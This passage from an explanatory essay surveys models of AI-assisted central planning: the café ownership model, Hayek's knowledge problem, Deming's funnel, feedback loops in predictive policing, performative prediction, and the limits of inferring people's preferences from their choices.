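Headquarters' own incentive is never weaker when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more whenever this condition holds. For example, if α is 0.2, central ownership produces more when coordination raises the return on effort by more than 60%. A smaller gain can be enough if headquarters' effort matters a lot.

In Hayek's case, a café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has and cannot pass on. A headquarters working with one manager can then do nothing with the other café, so that partnership gains nothing from coordination. The comparison becomes v/6 against v/6 + αv/2, and the managers should own the cafés. If AI lets headquarters acquire the knowledge along with the café, λ returns to the comparison and the first condition applies again.

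The last step deals with processing capacity. With N similar cafés, of which headquarters can coordinate only K, central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must be above about 12 to meet this condition if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only above about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. If AI raises K, even a small benefit from coordination is enough to justify central control.

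Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early signs of all three. In the 1980s, headquarters at the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

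The two companies are good evidence that computers let a headquarters take over local decisions. The market shares are weaker evidence, because most of the rise came before modern AI and has other possible causes, including private equity firms buying small businesses. More importantly, neither company planned an economy. Walmart can see from a supplier's price that tin has become scarce, as Hayek described. A planner for a whole society would have no outside prices to consult, and the café model includes nothing to replace them.

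### Which way the knowledge would travel

The economist Goldfarb, commenting on the paper in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that AI could just as well move decisions away from the centre. Much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in its marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already sets out many of the local decisions. If AI let café owners forecast demand and manage stock as well as a headquarters does, they might not need one. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it.

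In the café model, this amounts to AI raising α. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the two-café condition favours central ownership only when λ exceeds 3.4, instead of 1.6. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that knowledge could flow outwards, but think headquarters will still have the advantage where cafés depend heavily on one another. So the disagreement is mostly about whether AI will do more for coordination or for independence. The model can't be used to settle this, because α and λ are both inputs.

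Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly, including to small firms. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. These figures measure how many people have access to AI, not whether a café owner's AI would be as good as a headquarters' or have as much data to work with. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of a firm. He does not assume that decentralisation would be good, since widely available AI could also help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.

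Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several reasons why some decisions might stay local even if AI did everything. Signals take time to travel. People may insist on a human judge, or the law may require one. And AI agents would create new situations that no plan covered. The last reason seems the strongest, because it carries more weight as AI becomes more capable. If every café owner has an AI that changes the menu hourly, headquarters has far more to keep track of than it did when owners changed menus twice a year. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect the share of decisions that stay local to shrink.

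A fact can also be on record without anyone recognising that it matters. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a data engineer at an insurer who adds a step that turns addresses into locations. As a result, customers' risk scores reflect the demographic make-up of their neighbourhoods. The engineer sees the step as routine data preparation, and the colleagues who worry about fairness never hear of it. Gogoll points out that companies have no internal equivalent of prices to bring such knowledge together. A capable AI that read all the code could find the problem, provided that someone had asked it to look for unfairness.

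### What compression loses

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that describes models of society as coarse-grainings. They accept a good part of the case for AI. Paperwork in a Nebraska field office might be valuable when combined with statistics from Florida, even if nobody in the organisation knows it. Once the paperwork is machine-readable, a language model can bring the two together, which eases Hayek's problem. But AI is a coarse-graining too, like a price or a census category, because a language model keeps only some of the patterns in its training text. It will still lose details, though Farrell and Shalizi expect these to be different from those that older institutions lose.

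Their essay takes an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. With made-up numbers, the same example shows when the lost detail causes noise and when it causes systematic error. Suppose top-grade grain must score at least 80 out of 100 and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while the grade below sells for 80 cents. If loads reach buyers at random, one buyer may get grain that scores 95 and another grain that scores 82, but these differences are noise that averages out over many purchases. Now suppose the owner of a grain elevator, where farmers sell their crops, buys 100 bushels that score 90 and 50 that score 60. Mixed together they score exactly 80, so all 150 bushels sell at the top price and the owner gains $10 from the mixing. Farmers who grow better grain than the grade requires get nothing extra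 for it. The error is systematic because the owner can still see the detail that the grades leave out and profits from it.

A machine that graded every load precisely would end this trick, but not the incentive to find another. China's leaders have promoted provincial officials for economic growth, and the officials have learned to inflate the figures. Under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain as though there were a surplus, and more than 30 million people starved. Satellite images of the fields might have exposed the exaggeration. Farrell and Shalizi expect such manipulation to continue in a new form, with officials writing the documents that their superiors' language models will summarise. Dictators would also struggle to train a system to predict dissent, because a state that punishes open dissent has few examples of it.

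Farrell and Shalizi also argue that any statistical model gains accuracy in common cases by losing it in rare ones, and may give no warning when a rare case comes up. This is right for a model of a fixed size and a fixed set of data. But a larger model with more data can be more accurate in both, so the argument shows that some errors will remain, but not that they will be large.

Their objection to optimisation does not depend on how capable AI is. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that gave public jobs to the unemployed, aimed both to stimulate the economy and to give immediate help to unemployed people. Suppose one plan creates 10,000 jobs this winter and another creates 15,000 over the next three years. A computer can pick the better plan only after somebody has decided how much a job now is worth compared with a job later. If it is worth more than one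 and a half later jobs, the first plan is better. A more intelligent AI could not discover that number, because it is not a fact about the economy. An AI could ask everybody, but people would disagree and somebody would have to decide how to combine their answers.

This objection applies to fewer disagreements than it first seems to. Officials who argue about the two plans may really disagree about whether the second would create 15,000 jobs, which a better forecast could settle. Governments without AI use politics to settle the disagreements that forecasts can't, and governments with AI would have to do the same. The café model avoids this difficulty only because it treats everything the café produces as a single quantity.

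### People who read the forecast

Törnberg and Uitermark trace part of the dispute to two meanings of the word "complex". Physicists and computer scientists usually mean what the two authors call *systems complexity*, in which many simple parts, such as the ants in an anthill, interact to produce a whole that nobody could have predicted from the parts alone. Researchers who study this kind of complexity try to simplify it. The other kind, *anthropological complexity*, arises because things mean different things to different people and the meanings keep changing. Researchers who study it try to stop others from simplifying too much.

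Törnberg and Uitermark think society has more than systems complexity. Nations, markets and organisations exist only as long as people believe in them, and people can observe any regularity in their own behaviour and undo it. They conclude that there can be no social laws in the strong sense. This matters for planning because a society with only systems complexity would be like three-dimensional chess, which is very hard but has fixed rules, so a better computer would play it better.

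People will not necessarily undo a regularity in their behaviour just because they can. Commuters know about the rush hour and still drive in it because their employers expect them at nine. People need both a reason to change and the means to do so, as Kentucky's teachers had under the state's tests.

A controller can sometimes allow for people's reactions to its forecasts. Suppose 800 drivers would use a bridge if there were no traffic forecast, and one driver stays away for every two cars in the forecast. If the forecast were 800 cars, only 400 would come, but if it were about 533, about 533 would come. To find that number, the forecaster has to know how strongly drivers react, and drivers may react differently once they learn how the forecast works. A more capable AI would be better at estimating this, but the drivers would also have capable AI on their phones, so it is hard to say which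 side would gain.

Researchers now use language models to build simulated societies whose members can argue about a rule, reinterpret it or persuade each other to drop it. Törnberg and Uitermark think this may bring meaning into models of society that used to ignore it, but they warn of a problem they call *theory leakage*. Language models are trained on text that includes social science. If simulated residents sort themselves into separate neighbourhoods, as in Schelling's model, the language model may be reproducing that famous result from its training data. A planner who tested a policy this way could mistake a textbook answer for new evidence. The planner could not easily check, because the reason for each simulated decision is spread across billions of parameters.

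Greater capability could make theory leakage worse, since a model trained on more text will recognise more. Researchers can reduce it by testing models on findings that were unpublished when the models were trained, so it is a problem of method rather than a permanent limit. Törnberg and Uitermark do not measure how common it is. They think language models are as likely to encourage new overconfidence as to improve the study of society.

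### Facts that do not exist yet

Suppose a planner had an AI that could read every record, watch every shop and calculate instantly. Hayek's objections about scattered and tacit knowledge would lose much of their force, though people would still have reasons to hide things. But some facts would be missing because nobody had brought them into existence. Lange, for all his faith in computers, noticed this. The television industry created the demand for television sets, he wrote, so earlier market data were a poor guide to whether to build it. (He used the point against the market, whose prices reflect only present conditions.)

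A very capable AI might guess well what people will want, but to be sure it would have to offer them something and see what happened. The seller in Kaji and colleagues' model, who kept charging the wrong price, needed an experiment for the same reason. Firms in a market run such experiments constantly. A planner could run them too, and could start small. It is dangerous for one authority to try a single idea on everyone, because nobody is left to compare them with, and a failure hurts the whole country instead of one company's investors.

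Reasoning alone can show that some limits are permanent, because no amount of computing will produce a fact that does not yet exist or a weight that people have not agreed on. How much damage these limits do cannot be settled the same way, since a plan can leave out a great deal and still succeed, as the smallpox campaign did. Farrell and Shalizi say they are neither testing a theory nor predicting the future. The café model shows which way AI would push decisions under certain assumptions, but does not measure how strongly.

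Some researchers have begun to use simulations to compare forms of planning. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) runs both centralised and decentralised methods of allocating resources. By the paper's own account, it does not yet test them on a common discovery problem, although discovery was central to Hayek's objection. A fair test would have to hide facts from every planner, including some that can be discovered only by trying something new.

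## Mathematical models of a controller that misreads people's behaviour

Economists who argue about planning disagree over how much a controller could know. Some mathematicians instead assume the controller has got something wrong and calculate what happens when it acts. Their answers are exact only under each model's assumptions, and the size of the harm depends on numbers that somebody has to measure.

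### Correcting misses that are due to chance

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who taught quality management, used a funnel and a marble to show managers how easily they could make things worse. A player drops the marble through the funnel at a target, marks where it lands, and may move the funnel before the next drop. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, lists four rules for moving it:

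- leave the funnel where it is;
- move it from its present position by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction;
- put it as far from the target as the marble landed, but on the other side;
- put it directly over the spot where the marble last landed.

In Deming's funnel experiment, someone drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a target and follows one of four rules for moving the funnel after each drop. Leaving the funnel alone works best. The second rule shifts the funnel from its current position to cancel the last miss. This doubles the variance of where the marbles land if the random errors are independent and equally variable, because each miss then combines the errors from two drops. The last two rules place the funnel either directly over where the last marble landed or the same distance away on the opposite side of the target, and under both the misses grow without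 limit.

Suppose the manager of a swimming pool wants 200 visitors a day. At the present price the pool averages 200, and daily attendance varies by chance with a standard deviation of 20. The manager believes that each extra pound on the price keeps 10 people away, so after a day with 220 visitors, the manager raises the price by £2. But expected attendance at the old price was still 200, so the manager should now expect 180.

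Let *s* be the setting, meaning the average attendance at today's price, measured from the target. Let *e* be chance, with variance σ². Today's miss is *s* + *e*, and the manager moves the setting by *k* times the miss, in the opposite direction:

next *s* = *s* − k(*s* + *e*) = (1 − k)*s* − k*e*

Today's chance has nothing to do with today's setting, so their variances add. Once the process has settled, the setting has the same variance V every day:

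V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ², which gives V = kσ² / (2 − k)

Attendance varies with both the setting and chance, so its variance is V + σ², or

2σ² / (2 − k)

If the manager never changes the price, k is 0 and the variance is σ². If the manager corrects every miss in full, k is 1 and the variance doubles, which raises the standard deviation from 20 visitors to 28.

Now suppose the manager is also wrong about the visitors, and each pound really keeps 15 people away. Every correction then has one and a half times the effect the manager intended. For a manager who tries to correct the whole miss, k is the true response divided by the assumed one.

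| People each £1 really keeps away (manager assumes 10) | k | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 23 |
| 10 | 1 | 2σ² | 28 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 4σ² | 40 |
| 19 | 1.9 | 20σ² | 89 |
| 20 | 2 | no limit | no limit |

At k = 2, a chance surplus of 10 visitors leads to a price rise of £1, which cuts expected attendance by 20. The manager responds to that shortfall with a £2 discount, which brings in 40 more people, and the swings never die away. Each day's random variation adds to them, so the standard deviation is already about 128 after ten adjustments. The table also shows that a manager loses little by overestimating how strongly people respond, but loses control altogether by assuming the response is half its true strength.

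When k is 1.5, a manager who learned the visitors' true response would reduce the standard deviation from 40 to 28. Leaving the price alone would reduce it to 20, even if the manager learned nothing about visitors. Knowing that the misses are due to chance therefore helps more than a better model of behaviour.

The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* calls mistaking noise for signal "tampering". The funnel experiment cannot show the harm done by the opposite mistake, treating signal as noise, because its target never moves. The engineer Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the funnel's conditions are uncommon in continuous-process industries, where active control has given excellent results for decades.

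The algebra supports this objection. Suppose the pool's popularity also drifts, changing each day by a random amount that lasts, with variance *q*. The same steps then give a variance of

(2kσ² + q) / (k(2 − k))

A manager who does nothing now does worst, because the drift accumulates without limit. If *q* is half of σ², the best choice is to correct half of each miss, which gives a variance of 2σ², compared with 2.5σ² for full correction. If *q* is a tenth of σ², the best share to correct is about 27%. The best share depends on how much of the variation lasts, as it did in the forecasting experiments with people and language models.

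Smaller corrections also protect a manager who has misjudged how strongly visitors respond. If visitors are twice as sensitive as the manager thought, half-corrections have the effect of full ones, and the variance rises from 2σ² to 2.5σ². Full corrections would have the effect of double ones, and the variance would grow without limit. Caution can therefore partly replace a good model of behaviour, but it makes the manager slower to react to real changes.

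Engineers often do well with less caution. Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, that estimating a model and then acting as if it were true is "optimal or near optimal in a surprising number of scenarios".

### Patrols that follow the records

The pool manager can count the visitors at any price, but a police department that relies on its own patrols finds crime only where it sends them. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this feedback loop with an urn model, which probability theorists use for processes in which each success makes further success more likely.

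In the simplest version, one officer covers two districts. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The officer finds crime at the visited district's true rate, and the other district adds nothing to the records that day.

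Suppose the two districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer first finds a crime in A, A has two of the three balls, so it gets two thirds of the patrols and, on average, two thirds of the new records. The split therefore has no tendency to return to half. Each new record changes the split less as the urn fills up, so it eventually settles at a level that depends on chance in the early records.

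By a known theorem, the final share of patrols follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the numbers of balls of each colour at the start. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so one of two identical districts has a one in five chance of ending up with more than 90% of the patrols. With ten of each, A's final share averages 50%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If past bias means the records start at 60 to 40 in A's favour, A's share will stay at 60% on average, however many years of patrols follow.

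When the districts have different crime rates, chance no longer affects the final result. Suppose a visit to district A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to district B has an 11% chance. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. If patrols start evenly split, B supplies 52.4% of the new records. Those records bring B more patrols, which raise its share of new records above 52.4%. At every split between 0 and 100%, B's share of the new records is larger than its share of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, with probability one.

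If we ignore luck and follow only the averages, B's records grow as A's raised to the power 1.1, so starting from ten records each, B would not reach 90% of the patrols until the department had recorded about 350 billion crimes. For districts this similar, the theorem matters much less in practice than luck and old bias do.

Departments that forget old records end up sending all their patrols to one district far sooner, because new records then make up more of the total. PredPol, a commercial system used by police in Los Angeles and other cities, gives old crimes less weight and learns from a limited window. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving every ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each round. They took crime rates from estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, where the two districts with the most records had about 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The busier district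 should have received 56.7% of the patrols, in proportion to its crime rate, but over 1,000 simulated days it came to receive all of them.

Records and estimated drug use differed greatly in a third Oakland district, which had only 7 recorded incidents, against 609 in the top district, but an estimated 2.36 incidents a day. If officers split their time between these two districts according to the records, the third district would get about 1% of it, compared with 39% if they went by estimated drug use.

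Residents also report crimes, and those reports do not depend on where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the feedback but do not remove it. With equal weight on reports and patrol findings, their formula gives the busiest Oakland district about 60% of patrols in the long run, fairly close to the correct 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere, but the paper cites considerable evidence that they do not.

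The proposed correction is for the department to draw a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and to add the new record only if that ball is a different colour from the first. If *a* is A's share of the balls, new records for A build up at the rate *a* × (A's crime rate) × (1 − *a*), and those for B at the rate (1 − *a*) × (B's crime rate) × *a*. Both rates contain *a*(1 − *a*), so the ratio between them is the ratio of the crime rates, and the balls in the urn converge to that ratio.

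A department could instead keep every record and weight it by one divided by the district's share of patrols, a method that survey statisticians have used since the 1950s. If two equal districts get 90% and 10% of the patrols, and officers record 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second, both adjusted totals are 100. But in a district with 1% of the patrols, a single chance discovery counts as 100 crimes. Districts that officers never visit have no records to reweight, so the department would have to send some patrols at random.

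The correction filters the data going into a system, so a city could use it without changing the vendor's software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years. The algorithm's uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run and missed the true ratio. The correction brought them close to that ratio, though they were still noisy.

Reweighting cannot repair inaccurate records, a limitation noted in a column for the American Mathematical Society. If officers in one district record offences that officers elsewhere ignore, the corrected urn will still reflect that difference in recording. The urn model also leaves out deterrence, since its patrols never reduce crime.

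A more recent simulation suggests that policing without a predictive system can be worse. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared a predictive system for Baltimore with ordinary "hotspot" policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Feedback loops concentrated patrols under both. The predictive system was fairer and more accurate, but its bias grew faster in most scenarios.

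### The Lucas critique

In the urn model, people commit crimes at the same rate whatever the police do. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised models that treat behaviour as fixed in this way. Economists were using relationships estimated from past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that these relationships depended on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy could change them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) calls the critique a turning point in macroeconomic theory and traces the underlying worry to a 1928 thesis by Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that public forecasts of the economy would defeat themselves.

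The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, set out a small model that shows the problem well. Unemployment falls when inflation is higher than the public expected, and otherwise stays at its natural level:

unemployment = *u* − λ × (inflation − expected inflation) + chance

The government leaves out expectations and believes that unemployment depends on inflation itself. It tries to minimise the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation. The public understands the policy and forecasts it correctly.

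Suppose *u* is 6%, λ is 0.5, and the government starts by aiming for zero inflation. Inflation still varies a little by accident. The public doesn't expect these changes, so in the data each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. The government concludes that unemployment is 6 − 0.5 × inflation. If that were true, its best policy would be 2.4% inflation, which would bring unemployment down to 4.8%. But the public expects 2.4% too, so unemployment stays at 6%.

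If the government now re-estimates its equation from the new data, it finds the same slope and a higher starting point, 7.2 − 0.5 × inflation. It therefore raises inflation to 2.88%. Repeating the process takes inflation to 2.98% and eventually to 3%, where it settles. At that point the government's equation predicts 6% unemployment, which is correct on average. The country now has 3% inflation with no reduction in unemployment.

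All three steps of the old criticism are present here. But the harm depends on the public forecasting policy perfectly. If people took years to adjust, the government would gain some extra employment in the meantime and would misjudge only how long the gain could last. Lucas showed that such relationships can shift, but the size of the shift has to be determined separately for each one.

### When retraining settles

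Companies that use machine learning meet the same problem and usually deal with it by retraining the model on the newest data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of the effects of retraining. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

In the simple case of the bridge with 800 potential drivers, one driver stays away for every two cars in the forecast, so a forecast of about 533 comes true. A forecaster who doesn't know this will still approach 533 by publishing the previous day's count as each day's forecast. A forecast of 800 brings 400 cars, a forecast of 400 brings 600, and the next counts are 500, 550 and 525. If three drivers stay away for every two cars in the forecast, a forecast of 320 would come true, but a forecaster who starts at 300 and uses the same method gets 350 cars,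 then 275, then about 388. The swings grow until nobody drives across the bridge one day and all 800 drivers do the next.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a condition for retraining to settle:

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the furthest the data can move when the model changes by one unit. β limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss, the measure of error that the model is trained to minimise. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

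If the company changes its model by a distance *d*, the data shift by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε*d*. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit, the lowest point of the loss moves by at most εβ*d*/γ. Each round of retraining therefore moves the model by at most εβ/γ times the previous move, and if this ratio is below one, the moves shrink towards zero. For a forecaster who minimises squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The first bridge meets it, with ε = 0.5, and the second does not, with ε = 1.5.

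Retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is false, including the one about curvature. It also slows down as the ratio nears the limit, as *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes. At a ratio of 0.5, the distance to the resting point falls to 1% of its starting value in seven rounds, but at 0.95 it takes 90. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records with simulated applicants, who changed things like their number of credit lines to get better scores. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, but never settled when they could change a lot.

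Newer results need weaker conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a company that retrains repeatedly and then picks at random among its past models will approach stability however people respond. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the more familiar method of making smaller corrections. In Hardt's main example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes without promotion, and each predicted minute adds β minutes through promotion (a different β from the one in the condition above). With β at 0.5, retraining settles on a prediction of 20 minutes. With β at 1.5, the predictions keep growing, from 10 to 25 to 47.5 and so on.

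Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions, which divides each new one by 1 + δ. Retraining then settles whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With β at 1.5 and δ at 1, the prediction settles at 20 minutes, although people watch for 40. The platform gets stable predictions, but they are too low. The predictions still rank videos by merit if promotion works equally well for all of them. If it doesn't, the order can change even without a penalty. For example, the prediction for a 10-minute video with β at 0.2 then settles at 12.5 minutes, while the prediction for a 9-minute video with β at 0.5 settles at 18.

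The platform can also measure its own influence. If its successive predictions for a video are 10, 15 and 17.5 minutes, the second change is half the first, so β is 0.5 and the video's merit is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 minutes. Two rounds of retraining are enough in theory, but in practice the platform would need plenty of data. Hardt shows that the method stops working if β or the video's appeal changes between rounds.

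### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ, and the same numbers can also describe a lender.

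Suppose that 60% of one group of borrowers and 40% of another would miss a payment if the lender treated everyone alike. But the lender charges more to people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to miss a payment. For every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50%, the true rate moves 3 points in the same direction. The lender first predicts 60% for the first group, and 63% miss a payment. It retrains its model to predict 63%, and 63.9% miss a payment. With further retraining, the prediction and the true rate both settle at 64.3%. The prediction is now exactly right, but the lender's own pricing caused more than four points of that rate, and the lender cannot tell this from the new data.

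The optimal model predicts 75% for the first group and 25% for the second, which gives the lender the lowest squared error, about 2% lower than at the stable point. The true rates become 67.5% and 32.5%, so both predictions are exaggerated, but they have pushed the groups further apart and made their behaviour easier to predict. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this *steering*, as opposed to learning, and compares stable points to echo chambers. "Optimal" here means best for the accuracy of the lender's forecasts, and borrowers in the first group are worse off than under the stable model.

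Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models lie close together when people respond only weakly, so the difference between them hardly matters in that case. When people respond more strongly, the two models can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore proposes directly minimising the loss that results after people respond. To do that, a controller has to learn how people would respond to models it has not yet used.

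Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that are *calibrated*, meaning that of the people who get a 70% forecast, 70% have the outcome, even if people respond to forecasts in sudden jumps. But these predictions can also have the largest error of any available. For example, teachers at a school might adjust their effort so that whatever chance of passing the school publishes for a pupil comes true. If the school publishes 50% for everyone, half pass and the forecast is perfectly calibrated, though it doesn't distinguish the pupils who pass from those who fail. If it publishes 95% for everyone, the forecast is still perfectly calibrated, and nearly everyone passes. A school that checks only whether its forecasts come true would see no reason to switch from 50% to 95%.

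The basic theory assumes that people have no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fails for a borrower who is still paying off last year's high interest. Extensions of the theory allow for slower responses, but the simple condition above does not cover them.

### Actions that confirm a mistake

Statisticians have known since a 1966 paper by Robert Berk what happens to a learner with a misspecified model. With enough data, the learner becomes certain of whichever version of the model is closest to the truth. Closeness here means a low *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of

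ln(true probability of what happened / the model's probability of it)

Suppose 60% of people answer a reminder letter, but an agency considers only two possible response rates, 50% and 90%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true rate is 0.02 for 50% and 0.31 for 90%. Each letter therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 50% by e^0.29 on average, and after 20 letters the odds have typically grown more than 300-fold. Sending more letters makes the agency more confident that the rate is 50%, although it is actually 60%.

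Berk's learner only watches, but Esponda and Pouzo extended the result to learners whose actions affect what they see. In their *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, the learner takes the best action given its belief, and its belief is the closest fit, among the models it considers, to the data that action produces. They prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. The government with 3% inflation is in one. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) applies a version of this idea to learners with different attitudes to experimenting.

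One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples builds on a story by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and watches a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, and feedback has no effect. But the instructor believes that ability carries over in full and that any change must therefore come from the feedback.

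At first the instructor praises everyone above average and criticises everyone below it. Students who did well tend to do worse next time, and students who did badly tend to do better, like the schools that seemed to improve after inspections. On average, criticism therefore appears to raise performance by 0.8 standard deviations and praise to lower it by the same amount. The instructor starts criticising some students who did well, and only a dislike of giving dishonest feedback limits how far this goes.

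How far this goes depends on how strongly the instructor dislikes being dishonest, which Esponda and Pouzo make proportional to the student's distance from average. If the penalty for a dishonest remark is twice that distance, the instructor ends up criticising 81% of students. An instructor who did not mind being dishonest would criticise everyone. In the 81% case, the few students who still get praise did very well the first time, so they fall back by 1.43 standard deviations on average, while those who get criticism improve by 0.33. The data seem to show even more clearly that praise is harmful, but the instructor's choice of whom to praise produced this pattern.

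Here the mistake does come from the model's simplicity. With one more parameter, for how much of a performance carries over, the instructor could learn the truth from the same students. The instructor could also find the mistake by comparing the model's predictions with the results of students who started at different levels. For praised students who start two standard deviations above average, the model predicts a next score of 0.57, and for those who start one above, it predicts −0.43. Both groups actually average zero. Berk–Nash equilibrium assumes that the learner never makes such checks and never doubts the model.

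An oversimplified model can still lead to good decisions. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a worker who faces a tax that rises more and more steeply with income, and who wrongly thinks that every extra pound is taxed at the same rate. If the worker fits a straight line through the origin, its slope is the average tax rate, which is lower than the rate on extra income, so the worker works too much. If the line can start anywhere, its slope matches the true rate on extra income around the worker's present pay. The decision about how much to work depends on that rate, so the worker chooses exactly the right effort even though the model is wrong.

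### What an experiment has to vary

The instructor could avoid misjudging the effect of feedback by tossing a coin to decide whom to praise. Students' average performance would then not change after either praise or criticism, and the instructor would correctly conclude that feedback has no effect, but would still be wrong about how ability carries over.

Experiments don't always correct a misspecified learner, as Esponda and Pouzo warn. Suppose the government in their inflation model varied its policy at random and in secret. Every change would surprise the public, unemployment would respond, and the government would become more confident in its mistake. If it announced the changes in advance, the public would expect them and unemployment would hardly move, which would reveal the error. The experiment has to match the policy that the controller intends to follow, including what people will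 know about it.

The pool manager could measure how visitors respond to price by tossing a coin each day for 100 days to set the price £1 above or £1 below normal. If each extra pound keeps 15 people away, the estimate would have a standard error of about 2 visitors per pound, small enough to tell 15 from the assumed 10. Attendance would also vary less than under the manager's usual corrections, with a standard deviation of 25 instead of 40. The manager could then use the records to check whether busy days tend to follow one another after allowing for the price. If they don't, the misses are chance, and the manager can stop correcting them. However, regular visitors who hear about the coin might wait for a cheap day, which would make them look more sensitive to the price than they would be to a permanent change.

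## Theorems on inferring what people want from what they choose

The swimming-pool manager only had to predict how many people would come. A controller meant to give people what they want has a harder job, because it can observe only what they do and must try to work out what they want from that. This is called *reward inference*. Engineers use it to teach robots tasks that are hard to describe, and AI companies use it to train chatbots on people's choices between answers.

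Researchers usually describe a person's wants as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The person's *policy* is what they actually do in each situation. To get from the policy back to the rewards, an observer needs a behavioural model. *Perfect optimality* assumes that people always take the action that brings them the most reward in the long run. *Noisy rationality*, or *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that people choose better actions more often but sometimes slip:

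probability of action *a* = e^(βQ(*a*)) / (the sum of e^(βQ(*b*)) over every available action *b*)

Q(*a*) is the long-run value of action *a*, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better action. Suppose tea is worth 2 units to someone and coffee 1. They choose tea 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 99.3% when it is 5.

Real people behave in neither way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how wants lead to actions would answer many of the main questions in psychology. They think no realistic behavioural model will be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow settings. It therefore matters how wrong a model can be before it misleads us about what people want.

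### Opposite wants, same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone is not enough to infer what a person wants, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. For example, someone might set an alarm every night for six the next morning, then switch it off when it rings. Most of us would say that this person wants to get up early but has a weak will, but we cannot justify that judgement from their behaviour alone.

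They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, meaning whatever turns the person's wants into actions, biases included. The observer sees only what the two produce together, and very different pairs produce the same thing:

- the person wants to set alarms and switch them off, and does it perfectly;
- the person wants nothing at all, and would act this way whatever the rewards;
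- the person hates setting alarms and switching them off, and always does the worst thing by their own standards.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, does not rule out these silly ones, because they are among the simplest there are. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Any explanation of the sleeper's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it cannot be much shorter than a plain description of the behaviour. Each silly explanation is that description plus a few lines of code, such as "give a reward of 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else".

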